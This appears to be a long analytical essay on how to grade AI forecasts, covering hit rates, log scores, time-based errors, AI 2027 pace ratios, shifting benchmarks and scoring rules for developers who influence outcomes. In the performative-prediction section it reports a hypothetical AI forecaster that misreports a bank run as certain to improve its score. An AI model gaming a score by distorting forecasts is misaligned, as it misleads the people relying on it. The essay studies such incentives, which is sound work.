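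The checks also miss some of the most important errors. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters with four kinds of bias and ran the movement test on their forecasts. The test detected mild biases in 62–100% of simulations with 100 series of forecasts, depending on the bias, but in only 9–38% with ten series. When a forecaster started at 60% instead of the correct 50% and then updated correctly, the test flagged a bias only 5–6% of the time, about as often as for a forecaster who made no mistakes. Many disagreements about AI in 2100 may come from different starting points, and this test can't show which starting point is right.

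Conversely, a calibration check can miss errors that the movement test catches. Augenblick and Rabin describe a forecaster who forgets everything except the latest piece of evidence. Her forecasts never stop jumping around, so she badly fails the movement test, but she can be perfectly calibrated at every lead time.

AI forecasters provide some evidence that forecasts can be accurate on separate questions and still not fit together. The best AI forecasters now rival top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but Astral Codex Ten reports that around late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse on conditional questions. The institute's experts also said that a model asked to adopt the views of people who expect rapid AI progress raises all its AI forecasts without working out what those views imply. This weakness may already be smaller, and the institute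 is preparing a new test of conditional forecasting.

Consistency checks are better used to show forecasters their contradictions while they can still fix them. An expert who learns that she gave 60% by 2027 and 40% by 2030 has to decide which number she believes, and a grader can then score that one. Rewarding consistency itself would be a mistake, because forecasters could get perfect marks by choosing any curve, such as a 1% chance every year, and calculating all their answers from it.

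## Can forecasts of benchmarks, revenue and social effects share a unit?

In one year, the AI Digest survey's median forecasts were 20 percentage points too low on a benchmark, $14 billion too low on AI revenue and more than a percentage point too high on public concern about AI. Averaging those three errors directly would make no sense. Graders can instead count hits, score probabilities or convert each error into time.

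### Counting hits

A hit rate works for any subject, because every checkable claim either comes true or doesn't. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions per edition and grades them a year later. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate was 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half.

The forecasts carry no probabilities, so it's hard to know whether 48% is good. If each had a 20% chance at the time, we would expect 14 hits, and 33 would be excellent. If each had a 60% chance, we would expect 41. The report argues that most of its predictions concerned unlikely events. Some did, such as the prediction that the chip-equipment maker ASML would grow from a market value of about $165 billion to $500 billion within a year. But a hit on that prediction would add no more to the total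 than a hit on the prediction that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019, and the highest figure the report found was 1.45 million.

Some rulings were generous. The full list, in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), includes a forecast that small image-recognition models would match the best accuracy, 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters. The report counted this as a hit, although the closest model reached 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters. It counted only a partial hit when about four quantum machine-learning startups appeared instead of the predicted five. Another hit was a forecast about a large AI company acquiring a chip company, which the list says the 2024 edition broadened to "acquires or builds".

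A hit rate also treats an event that comes late like one that never comes. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. It marked this prediction as a miss in 2019, though chips were at the centre of US export controls by 2022. The report defends this strictness by arguing that a forecast must be able to be wrong about timing. That's fair, but a grader who wants to know how wrong the timing was needs a different measure.

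### Scoring distributions on a log scale

If forecasters give probability distributions, a grader can use the CRPS or the log score. Taking logarithms first makes sense for quantities that grow exponentially, since the main uncertainty is about the growth factor.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, predicted the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for December 2026. Her median was $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. In dollars, $300 billion is almost four times as far from her median as $60 billion is ($190 billion against $50 billion). In natural logarithms, the distances are 1.00 and 0.61, which fits better with the equal chances she gave to results beyond those two figures.

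Taking logarithms keeps the CRPS proper, because a distribution over revenue is also a distribution over the logarithm of revenue. An error of 0.69 then means a factor of two for any quantity. But a log scale doesn't suit benchmark scores, which can't exceed 100%. It would count a rise from 1% to 2% as much as a rise from 49% to 98%.

The log score avoids this choice of scale if the grader compares two forecasts of the same quantity. Let $f$ be a forecaster's probability density for revenue and $g$ her density for its logarithm. Then

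$$-\ln f(x) = -\ln g(\ln x) + \ln x$$

The extra term $\ln x$ depends only on the result, so it is the same for every forecaster and cancels when the grader subtracts one log score from another. A forecast that scores 0.69 higher than a reference forecast gave twice as much density to what happened, whether the question was about a benchmark, revenue or an opinion poll. This difference in log scores is probably the best common unit available, but it requires full distributions from both the forecaster and the reference, and most AI forecasts are a single number or a story.

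### Converting errors into time

Single numbers can still share a unit if the grader asks how early or late the world reached them. For a quantity that grows by a steady factor each year,

$$\text{months early} = 12 \times \frac{\ln(\text{result}/\text{forecast})}{\ln(\text{yearly growth factor})}$$

The survey's median forecast for the three companies' combined revenue at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI estimates that revenue grew about 4.8-fold that year, so it would have passed $16 billion about five months early. On the cybersecurity test Cybench, the best score rose from 35% to 82%, while the forecast was 62%. If the score rose steadily, it also passed the forecast about five months early. The two errors look very different in dollars and percentage points but are about the same size when measured in time.

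This is harder when a forecast was too high. If the world hasn't reached the predicted value by the grading date, the delay is right-censored, meaning the grader knows only its minimum length in months.

Forecast errors are also easy to explain when measured in time. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that a scenario's predictions for August 2025 came true in September, "late by weeks, not months". Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, suggests that readers would have done well to assume that what AI company leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months.

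The first of those two examples describes lateness as a fixed delay, and the second describes it as a slower pace. Suppose that nine months after a forecast, the world has made only six months' worth of the predicted progress. The forecast is three months behind, and progress is running at two thirds of the predicted speed. A milestone forecast for month 21 would arrive in month 24 if the delay stayed the same, but halfway through month 32 if the speed did. We can't know from one check which pattern will continue.

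### How the AI Futures Project calculates the pace

In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, AI takes over coding at the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent during that year. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario with events up to the end of 2025. For each quantity, it estimates a pace ratio, which is the observed speed of progress divided by the predicted speed. A ratio of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast as predicted.

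To calculate one, we find the moment at which the scenario reached today's actual value, then divide the scenario's time to that moment by the time that has really passed. If $x_0$ is the starting value, $x$ the actual value and $\hat{x}$ the predicted value for the same date, then steady exponential growth gives

$$\text{Pace ratio} = \frac{\ln(x/x_0)}{\ln(\hat{x}/x_0)}$$

For steady growth in a straight line, the ratio is $(x - x_0)/(\hat{x} - x_0)$.

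OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024. The scenario predicted $18 billion for the end of 2025, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. The natural logarithm of 20/5.5 is 1.29 and that of 18/5.5 is 1.19, so the ratio of actual to predicted growth is 1.09. At the predicted growth rate, reaching $20 billion would have taken about 13 months instead of the actual 12. Assuming straight-line growth gives a ratio of 1.16.

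These are the results for some of the other quantities. The first two ratios are reconstructed from the published figures, so they may differ slightly from those in the project's spreadsheet. The third row gives the project's own values.

| Quantity | Scenario | What happened | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding problems), from 72% | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | 0.19 |
| OpenAI's valuation, from $300 billion | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.3–0.5 |
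| Longest coding task AI completes 80% of the time | Two versions | METR's measurements | 0.66 or 1.04 |

The valuation has a range because the figures are dated only by month. The last row has two ratios because the project's original graph contained an error. Progress was 0.66 times the pace on that graph and 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the underlying model. Comparing progress with the original graph is the fairer test of what the project published, but the corrected trajectory is a better guide to whether its model works.

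### From many ratios to one

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project summarised progress as "roughly 65%" of the predicted pace. It had 15 ratios, seven of them about computing power. Their mean was 75% and their median was 84%. The project thought these figures gave too much weight to computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so it preferred to summarise each category before combining them, which gave 58–66%.

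That reasoning is sensible, since progress in capabilities matters more to the scenario than the number of chips. But the choice of method greatly affects the date we get from the ratio. The scenario's takeoff begins 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 32 months, in late 2027, and end in mid-2029. At 58% it would begin around April 2028, and at 84% around May 2027. If graders fix the weights in advance, nobody can suspect them of choosing the method that gives the more convenient date.

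Averaging ratios can also give contradictory results depending on whether they compare speeds or times. If one quantity moves at twice the predicted speed and another at half of it, their speed ratios average 1.25, which suggests that progress is ahead of schedule. But the first takes half the predicted time to reach its milestone and the second takes twice as long, so on average they take 25% longer than predicted. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases, but it fails if any ratio is zero, so the median is often more practical.

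The project doesn't expect a constant pace either. It expects growth in training compute and staff to slow, so it moved its takeoff forecast to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at roughly 70–90% and used 75% for its calculations. An AI good enough to replace a leading company's human programmers would arrive in mid-2027 at a 75% pace, or in early 2028 at 60%. Kokotajlo moved his own forecast earlier by only one month in response to this evidence, because three other methods already gave similar dates.

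The rise from 65% to 75% doesn't show that progress sped up. Between the two gradings, the project dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the very slow one on SWE-bench Verified, and its late-2025 predictions about computing power. It also began to estimate the effect of publicly available AI on research separately from that of AI inside companies. A grader who wanted to measure a change in pace would have to apply the same method to the same quantities at both dates.

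The spread was still wide in August. The scenario's biggest error was on public salience, meaning how important an issue people consider AI to be, and the survey used to measure it showed no progress. The project wondered whether it should have picked a better measure, because AI does seem more prominent than a year earlier. Perhaps it should have, but replacing a measure only after it has produced a bad grade would bias the record.

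### The dispute over research uplift

One of the lowest ratios in February, 17%, was for research uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software research. Critics considered this damning, because the scenario depends on AI accelerating its own development.

The low figure came mostly from the starting point. In an invented example, a scenario starts with AI speeding up research by 20% and predicts 50% by the end of the year. The best estimate at year-end is 25%, so uplift has risen by 5 points instead of 30, and the pace ratio is 0.17. New evidence then suggests that the speedup at the start of the year was only 2%. Measured from there, uplift has risen by 23 points, and the ratio is 0.77.

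Something similar happened to AI 2027. The AI Futures Project told readers that it had published the scenario before METR released a trial in which experienced programmers were slower with AI coding tools, so its estimate of uplift in early 2025 was too high. It said uplift had grown significantly by late 2025, but only to about the level it had originally estimated for early 2025. It considered the grading "arguably" too harsh.

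The reply is right about speed, but progress was still behind the forecast. If progress starts from a lower level than predicted and then rises at about the predicted rate, it is late by a roughly fixed amount. Extrapolating a pace of 17% would greatly exaggerate that delay, while substituting the revised starting point would hide a real mistake. Publishing the error in the starting level separately from the error in growth would be clearer. The project concluded in August that reality was behind on this measure but that "pace" was an awkward way to describe it.

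Uplift is hard to measure. METR's later estimates were 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Responses to an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff had a geometric mean of 4, and Kokotajlo's median for coding was 2. The choice among these numbers could easily matter more than how the ratio is calculated.

### What a pace ratio leaves out

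A pace ratio ignores how confident the forecaster was. Suppose Kim and Lee both publish the same scenario, but Kim gives an 80% chance that the real pace will be between 0.5 and 2, while Lee gives an 80% chance that it will be between 0.9 and 1.11. If the pace turns out to be 0.65, they get the same ratio. A log score separates them (lower is better, and scores for densities can be negative):

| | Kim | Lee |
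|---|---|---|
| Log score if the pace is 1 | 0.30 | −1.58 |
| Log score if the pace is 0.65 | 0.62 | 12.15 |

(The calculation assumes bell-shaped distributions over the logarithm of the pace.)

This omission matters for AI 2027. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Because the scenario was built on their most likely year, it should place events earlier than their medians would, and they should have expected a ratio below 1.

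Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, much later than the March 2027 date in the trajectory used for grading. The trajectory reaches a superhuman coder 23 months after publication and his median about 63 months after, so his median implied a little under 40% of the scenario's pace. If progress continued at 65% of that pace, a superhuman coder would arrive well before his median. Readers therefore can't tell from the 65% figure whether he was too optimistic or too pessimistic about AI progress, although many would take it as evidence that AI is moving more slowly than he expected.

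A pace ratio also can't score predictions without numbers. The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but by early 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated the lead at zero to two months. The scenario also described China consolidating its AI projects under the state in mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. The project graded these points in words, so a reader who sees only "75%" won't learn about either error.

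### Capabilities and revenue side by side

The AI Digest survey makes it possible to compare different subjects at the same lead time, because the same people forecast all of them for the end of 2025. Epoch AI published the forecasts, the results and the share of respondents whose 80% intervals contained the result. The pace ratios in this table come from those figures, using logarithms for revenue and straight lines for the rest:

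| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result | Pace ratio | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 | 77% |
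| Combined revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.52 | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.11 | 73% |

The errors on revenue and public concern went in opposite directions, so they don't show a general rule that people overestimate AI's effects on the world and underestimate its test scores. Cotra's own forecasts tended toward the reverse, somewhat too high on most of the benchmarks and far too low on revenue.

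The revenue ratio has the same weakness as the one for research uplift. Survey respondents saw a revenue figure of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024, but Epoch AI puts the real total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Measuring both the forecast and the result from $6.4 billion raises the ratio from 1.52 to 1.70. But many respondents seem to have multiplied the figure they saw by a growth factor. Comparing their implied factor of 3.4 with the actual factor of about 4.8 lowers the ratio to 1.27. Respondents expected too little growth under all three calculations.

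The ratios also have different limits. SWE-bench Verified started at 71.7% and can't go above 100%, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.74, while revenue had no ceiling. If the starting score were the 55% that early respondents saw, before OpenAI announced its o3 model, the SWE-bench ratio would be 0.78 instead of 0.56.

The last column needs no conversion, and its average is 77%, close to the intended 80%. But each row has only one result, so one surprise can make most of the intervals miss at once. The 58% for revenue comes from 111 respondents forecasting the same result, and showing that people are overconfident about revenue in general would take many more questions. Only about a third of respondents gave usable intervals. Rewarding people for reaching 80% would be a mistake, because someone could reach it by giving absurdly wide intervals on four questions out of five and an absurdly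 narrow one on the fifth.

Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, so the median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI removed that category in April 2025.

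### When the yardstick changes

Over a long lead time, a measure will often change even if its name stays the same. A major update to OSWorld in July 2025 altered most of its tasks, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live websites. Epoch AI first recorded the best score at the end of the year as 66.3%, but it was later corrected to 72.6%. That correction alone raised the pace ratio from 1.18 to 1.35. *Checking in on AI-2027* initially compared the scenario's OSWorld forecast with scores on a successor, OSWorld-Verified, until a reader noticed. Its author still considers the two tests interchangeable, but that needs to be checked using systems scored on both.

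Different testers can also get different results on the same benchmark. The starting score of about 24% on FrontierMath came from OpenAI's tests of o3, but the final result came from Epoch AI's tests, whose highest score for o3 was 18.7%.

In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Corrections like this can look like progress even when a model hasn't improved. If a fifth of a test's problems have wrong answer keys, a model that can solve half of all the problems will score 40% before the correction and 50% afterwards. A forecast of 40% would look exactly right on the old version and ten points too low on the new one.

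SWE-bench Verified shows how a flawed test can distort a grade. OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems, mostly ones that models kept failing, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of those, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Models had also seen some of the problems in training, which could push scores up. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. The forecasts of 85% and 88% were close to or above the score that a good programmer could expect without knowing what the faulty tests required, so those tests may explain part of the "slow" progress on this benchmark.

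METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete has changed too. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) adopted a new version, Time Horizon 1.1, which showed a faster trend. Partly for that reason, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. At the new rate, a 16-fold increase takes 16 months instead of 22. New models and further analysis also contributed to the revision, so it isn't clear how much came from the new measure.

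Even a stable version of the measure may not track real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmark tasks are tidier than actual research. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than AI 2027 predicted. If he is right, the ratio could be 1.04 on METR's tasks but much lower on research. That would make the scenario's consequences less likely, but a forecast of METR's measure should still be graded on that measure.

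Changes to survey questions raise a similar problem. The US Census Bureau broadened the question it asks businesses about their use of AI, and a broader question will count more businesses as users even if none has changed what it does. A grader can link the two series by multiplying their growth factors, as statisticians do with price indexes. Suppose use rises from 6% to 9% under the old question, then from 18% to 21% under the new one. Use grew 1.5-fold and then 1.17-fold, or 1.75-fold altogether, while comparing 21% with 6% would give 3.5-fold. Linking assumes that use grows at similar rates under both definitions.

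### Rules for re-grading

Most of these problems have workable solutions if the grader decides on them early:

- Name the version of the benchmark, the tester and the exact survey wording in the forecast, and say what happens if any of them disappears.
- Keep using the original measure for as long as someone maintains it. If a new version replaces it, test several of the same systems on both versions before converting any scores.
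- When a correction changes the results, recalculate the starting value and the forecast as well. Comparing an old start with a corrected result is worse than using the flawed measure throughout.
- If a measure ends with no comparable successor, score the forecast on the last date with valid data, or cancel the question for everyone. Don't decide after checking who would benefit.
- If a result goes beyond what the test can measure, record it as "above the limit" and score the probability that the forecaster gave to that. Cotra's median for METR's measure at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she noted that METR would need new tasks to measure even that accurately.
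- Publish the original grade next to the revised one, and recalculate earlier totals whenever the set of questions changes.

It also helps to state in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for its eight verdicts (three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade) on an essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027.

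Cotra predicted that by the end of 2026 AI probably still couldn't write a publishable mathematics paper from scratch. By mid-2026, AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions, but people doubted that they could explain the work well enough to write the papers. In *hurtling through 2026* (2026), she called the result ambiguous but "beaten in spirit", since she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. A strict grader would leave the forecast unresolved until December and record her comment beside it.

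## Why do scoring rules lose their guarantee when the developer makes the forecast?

The Brier score has been proven to reward honesty when the probability of the event is fixed and the forecaster cares only about the score. Both conditions may fail when an AI company forecasts its own systems. The forecast can attract staff and money that make the event more likely, and managers can often decide whether the event happens at all. Investors may also reward a bold forecast years before anyone can score it.

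### When publishing a forecast changes the odds

A performative forecast is one whose publication changes the probability of what it predicts. Suppose a developer publishes a probability $r$ that its next model will pass some test this year, and the publicity moves the true probability to

$$q = 0.4 + 0.3r$$

In an invented example, an event has a 40% chance of happening if the developer forecasts 0% and a 70% chance if it forecasts 100%, and the chance rises linearly in between. The only forecast that matches the probability it produces is 0.4/0.7, or about 57.1%. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls such a forecast a fixed point and uses it as the standard of honesty.

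The developer can get a better Brier score by saying something else. Its expected score is

$$q(1-r)^2 + (1-q)r^2 = 0.4 - 0.5r + 0.4r^2$$

The expected score is lowest when $r$ is 62.5%. The true probability is then 58.75%, so the developer has overstated it by 3.75 percentage points. An honest forecast would score 0.2449, so overstating improves the score only slightly, to 0.2438.

To see where the gain comes from, write the expected score as $q(1-q) + (r-q)^2$. A slight exaggeration adds almost nothing to the second term, because the square of a small error is tiny. But it pushes the true probability further from 50%, which lowers the first term straight away. At the best report,

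$$r - q = s\,\big(r - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

where $s$ is how far the true probability moves for each unit of reported probability (0.3 here). The error therefore grows with both influence and confidence. With the same influence, a developer whose honest forecast is 80% does best to report 100%, although the true probability is then only 86%. Below 50% the exaggeration goes the other way, and an honest 30% becomes 15%.

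Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem. For each rule, there is some mild way for the forecast to influence events that keeps the only honest forecast from getting the best expected score. Under fairly broad assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never honest. In their 948 simulated cases, each with five possible outcomes, that forecast's average error was equivalent to moving about seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another.

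If a grader knows the maximum influence that a forecast can have, she can in theory design a proper rule for yes/no questions that keeps the error as small as she likes. But the rule must then penalize the same mistake far more at some probabilities than at others. In the example above, an exponential rule could reduce the error from 3.75 points to one, but a small mistake would lower the expected score about 150 times as much at a true probability of 67% as at 50%. Reducing the error to half a point would raise that factor to about 22,000. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this guarantee has similarly uneven penalties, and they consider it unrealistic to pay an expert millions of dollars near two thirds and a few cents near one half.

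With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecaster's influence on the outcome is weak, the unavoidable error is at least proportional to that influence. Forecasts of arrival dates have this problem because "2027", "2028" and "later" are already three outcomes. Splitting the forecast into yes/no questions and adding up the Brier scores, as the CRPS does, doesn't avoid it, because the total is still a scoring rule for the whole distribution.

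When a forecast can affect the outcome, more than one forecast can be honest. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and whose readers withdraw their money if the forecast alarms them. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate once published. The bank's customers would surely prefer 10%, but 10% and 90% have the same expected Brier score of 0.09. The AI can improve its expected score to 0.05 by misreporting that a run is certain, which makes a run about 95% likely.

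Some procedures do lead to honest forecasts. A forecaster could start at 50%, work out what the true probability would be if she published that, change her forecast to match, and repeat. In the first example, this takes her to 55%, then 56.5%, and eventually 57.1%. An engineer could train an AI forecaster to work this way, but a company that knows 62.5% would score better has no reason to stop at 57.1%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that prices in a prediction market end up close to a fixed point if every trader is small, but a developer trading on its own product probably wouldn't be a small trader.

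Forecasts can also make themselves less likely to come true. A prediction that a candidate is almost certain to win may keep her supporters at home. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models this effect and finds that forecasters do best by understating their confidence instead of exaggerating it. A reader who doesn't know whether publicity will make the predicted outcome more or less likely therefore can't tell which way to correct a developer's forecast.

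### When the developer can decide the outcome

Developers can often bring about the event directly, without relying on publicity. An honest developer's expected Brier score is $q(1-q)$, which falls to zero as the event's probability $q$ approaches 0 or 1.

Suppose a company gives itself a 70% chance of releasing a model by December, for an expected score of 0.21. By skipping some safety tests, it could raise the chance to 95% and improve its expected score to 0.05. It could also cancel the model, forecast 0% and get a perfect score of zero. Either choice would improve its score even if it were a bad decision.

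The developer still has an incentive to influence the outcome after it publishes its forecast. Once it has reported $r$, its expected score is $r^2 + q(1-2r)$, where $q$ is the chance of the event. A developer that reported 80% improves its expected score by 0.006 for every percentage point it adds to $q$, and one that reported 20% improves its score by the same amount for every point it takes away. Making an unlikely event even less likely is welcome if the event is a security breach, but not if it is finishing a safety report on time.

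*Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) studies how to avoid rewarding harmful actions. A market on terrorist attacks might encourage terrorism, and a company's internal market on a product launch might encourage sabotage. The paper calls a method principal-aligned if it gives nobody a reason to take actions that harm the principal, whoever asked for the forecasts.

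On a yes/no question, adding a bonus for the good outcome can achieve this. Suppose an employee gives a launch a 10% chance of success. Her Brier score will be 0.81 if it succeeds and 0.01 if it fails, so she has a reason to want failure. A one-point bonus for success removes that reason, because failure can improve her Brier score by at most one point. Her best report is still what she believes, since the bonus doesn't depend on her report.

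Shi and colleagues identify all the proper scoring rules that are principal-aligned, and show that a principal who uses one with $n$ participants may have to pay roughly $n$ times as much as with an ordinary method. The launch example partly shows why, since all 50 employees need the bonus if any one of them could sabotage the product.

A bonus also requires agreement about which outcome is good. Most people would oppose sabotaging a product launch, but they disagree about whether an AI company should reach human-level AI soon. If a grader included the bonus in a company's score, the company could raise that score by running successful projects without forecasting any better.

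Barring anyone who can influence the outcome from forecasting it would be simpler, but it would exclude some of the best-informed people. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) gives the example of congressional staffers, who may know more than the public about an upcoming vote but can also affect it. AI developers are in a similar position with their unreleased models.

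A developer's control over an outcome can also look like forecasting skill. Suppose outsiders give the December release a 60% chance. The company's managers then decide to go ahead with the release and publish a forecast of 95%, which is accurate. The outsiders' expected Brier score is 0.17 and the company's is 0.05. The usual adjustment for difficulty subtracts one score from the other, which would credit the company with 0.12 points of skill for knowing its own decision. This advantage is probably largest at short lead times, when the company has already made many of the decisions. A developer with an excellent record on next month's releases may therefore be no better than anyone else at forecasting AI ten years ahead.

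### When a developer gains from being believed

A developer has a reason to distort its forecast when it benefits from the forecast itself, for example because a high number attracts investors. A financial stake in the event doesn't by itself create that reason. If a company will earn more when AI revenue grows, it will get that money whatever it predicted.

Suppose each unit of stated probability brings the developer a benefit $B$, and the developer gives its Brier score a weight of $w$. It can't affect the outcome, so it chooses $r$ to minimise

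$$w\big[q(1-q) + (r-q)^2\big] - Br$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $2w(r-q) = B$, so the best report is

$$r = q + \frac{B}{2w}$$

A heavier penalty for inaccuracy makes the distortion smaller but never removes it. If the company gains from a low number, perhaps because it wants to reassure regulators, $B$ is negative and the forecast is too low. (A forecast can't go below 0% or above 100%, so the distortion stops there.)

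The benefit usually comes when the company publishes the forecast, but the score comes $T$ years later. If the developer discounts the score by a factor $d$ for each year of waiting, the best report becomes

$$r = q + \frac{B}{2w\,d^{\,T}}$$

To illustrate, let $B/(2w)$ be 0.02 in size and let $d$ be 0.8. The last column shows a company that wants to play down a risk whose true probability is 10%:

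| Lead time | Weight left on the score | Distortion | Reported risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 80% | 2.5 points | 7.5% |
| 3 years | 51% | 3.9 points | 6.1% |
| 5 years | 33% | 6.1 points | 3.9% |
| 10 years | 11% | 19 points | 0% |

The discount is as high as 20% a year partly to cover the chance that the managers will have left or that nobody will remember the forecast. Under these assumptions, the same penalty deters much less at ten years than at one. To keep the ten-year distortion down to 2.5 points, the penalty would have to be about 7.5 times as heavy as for a one-year forecast.

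This also makes a developer's near and far forecasts harder to compare. An exaggeration of 2.5 points adds only 0.0006 to the expected Brier score, while one of 19 points adds about 0.035. If a developer's accuracy falls with lead time, part of the reason could be weaker incentives rather than a lack of knowledge.

Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, prove a more general version of this result. They describe a city that asks experts about the risk of a flood before deciding how much to spend on barriers. Some experts have ties to construction companies, and others own property that would lose value if the city built the barriers. Whatever payment scheme the city uses, there are some beliefs for which its spending will be wrong by at least

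$$\frac{\text{outside stakes}}{\text{budget for paying experts}} \times \text{sensitivity of the decision to the forecasts}$$

The first factor plays the same role as $B/(2w)$. The city can shrink the error by raising the budget, asking more experts or reacting less strongly to what they report. Asking more experts won't help much with AI if the relevant information is inside one company. Wüthrich and colleagues are more optimistic about bribes from third parties, because a large enough budget can stop them completely by making them unprofitable.

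A grader who knows exactly what a forecaster gains from her report can cancel out that gain. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) imagines a mayor who will hire a banquet hall if rain looks likely, and a weather forecaster who may be related to the hall's owner. He proposes a "compensation rule", a payment that combines with the forecaster's own interest to form a proper score. In the formula above, charging the developer $B$ for each unit of stated probability would leave only the Brier score, and the best report would be $q$ again.

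If the grader's estimate of $B$ is wrong by $b$, a distortion of $b/(2w)$ remains. Boutilier similarly shows that when the expert's interests are uncertain, the decision maker can limit the misreporting but generally can't prevent it. An AI company's forecast may affect investors, job applicants and regulators at once. The company itself probably couldn't reliably estimate the value of these effects, and an outside grader is even less likely to.

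### Forecasts that depend on the developer's decisions

One proposed remedy is to ask the developer for a separate forecast for each decision it might make. For example, it could give one probability of a serious incident if it releases a model in June and another if it waits until December.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, explain when conditional forecasts work. They imagine officials who introduce social distancing if a forecaster says that a wave of COVID-19 is more likely than not. The wave will come unless they act, so any single forecast will be wrong. But the forecaster can correctly say that there will be a wave if the officials do nothing and no wave if they introduce distancing.

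A conditional forecast has one right answer if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision. That might be true when the decision is a model's release date, but not if the forecast also changes how carefully people use the model afterwards. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can be hard to justify in practice.

Ordinary scoring rules can reward lies when a forecast influences a decision, because nobody finds out what would have happened under the other decision. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, one option has a 50% chance of success, another has a 25% chance, and a manager chooses whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. If she says that the better option has only a 20% chance, the manager chooses the worse one and she expects a score of 0.19. Her forecast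 for the chosen option is right, and nobody will test the false one. A developer that makes both the forecast and the decision can improve its expected score without misleading a manager, by choosing the more predictable option.

Boeken and colleagues prove that no useful ordinary scoring rule is proper for every way forecasts might affect decisions. They offer two solutions that go beyond such rules.

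The first applies when the decision maker always chooses the option that looks best given the forecasts. It rewards the forecaster mainly for how well the decision turns out, an approach Oesterheld and Conitzer had already studied in *Decision Scoring Rules*. It also adds a smaller reward for accuracy, which must be less than the difference in expected value between any two options so that nobody gains by steering the decision towards a worse one.

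In the example, suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, so the expected value of the outcome differs by 0.25 between the two forecasters, and suppose perfect accuracy earns 0.2. The honest forecaster then expects $0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.75 = 0.65$. The liar expects $0.25 + 0.2 \times 0.8125 = 0.41$.

The grader needs to know how far apart the options are, and everyone has to agree on what a good result is. But an AI company and the public might value an early release very differently. The total also depends mostly on how good the available options were, so it doesn't measure forecasting skill on its own.

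The second solution grades only the forecaster's error, $(r-q)^2$, and leaves out $q(1-q)$, the part of the Brier score that falls when an event becomes more certain. This requires repeated outcomes. If one forecast covers $n$ similar cases and the event happens in a share $\hat{p}$ of them, the grade is

$$(\hat{p} - r)^2 - \frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n-1}$$

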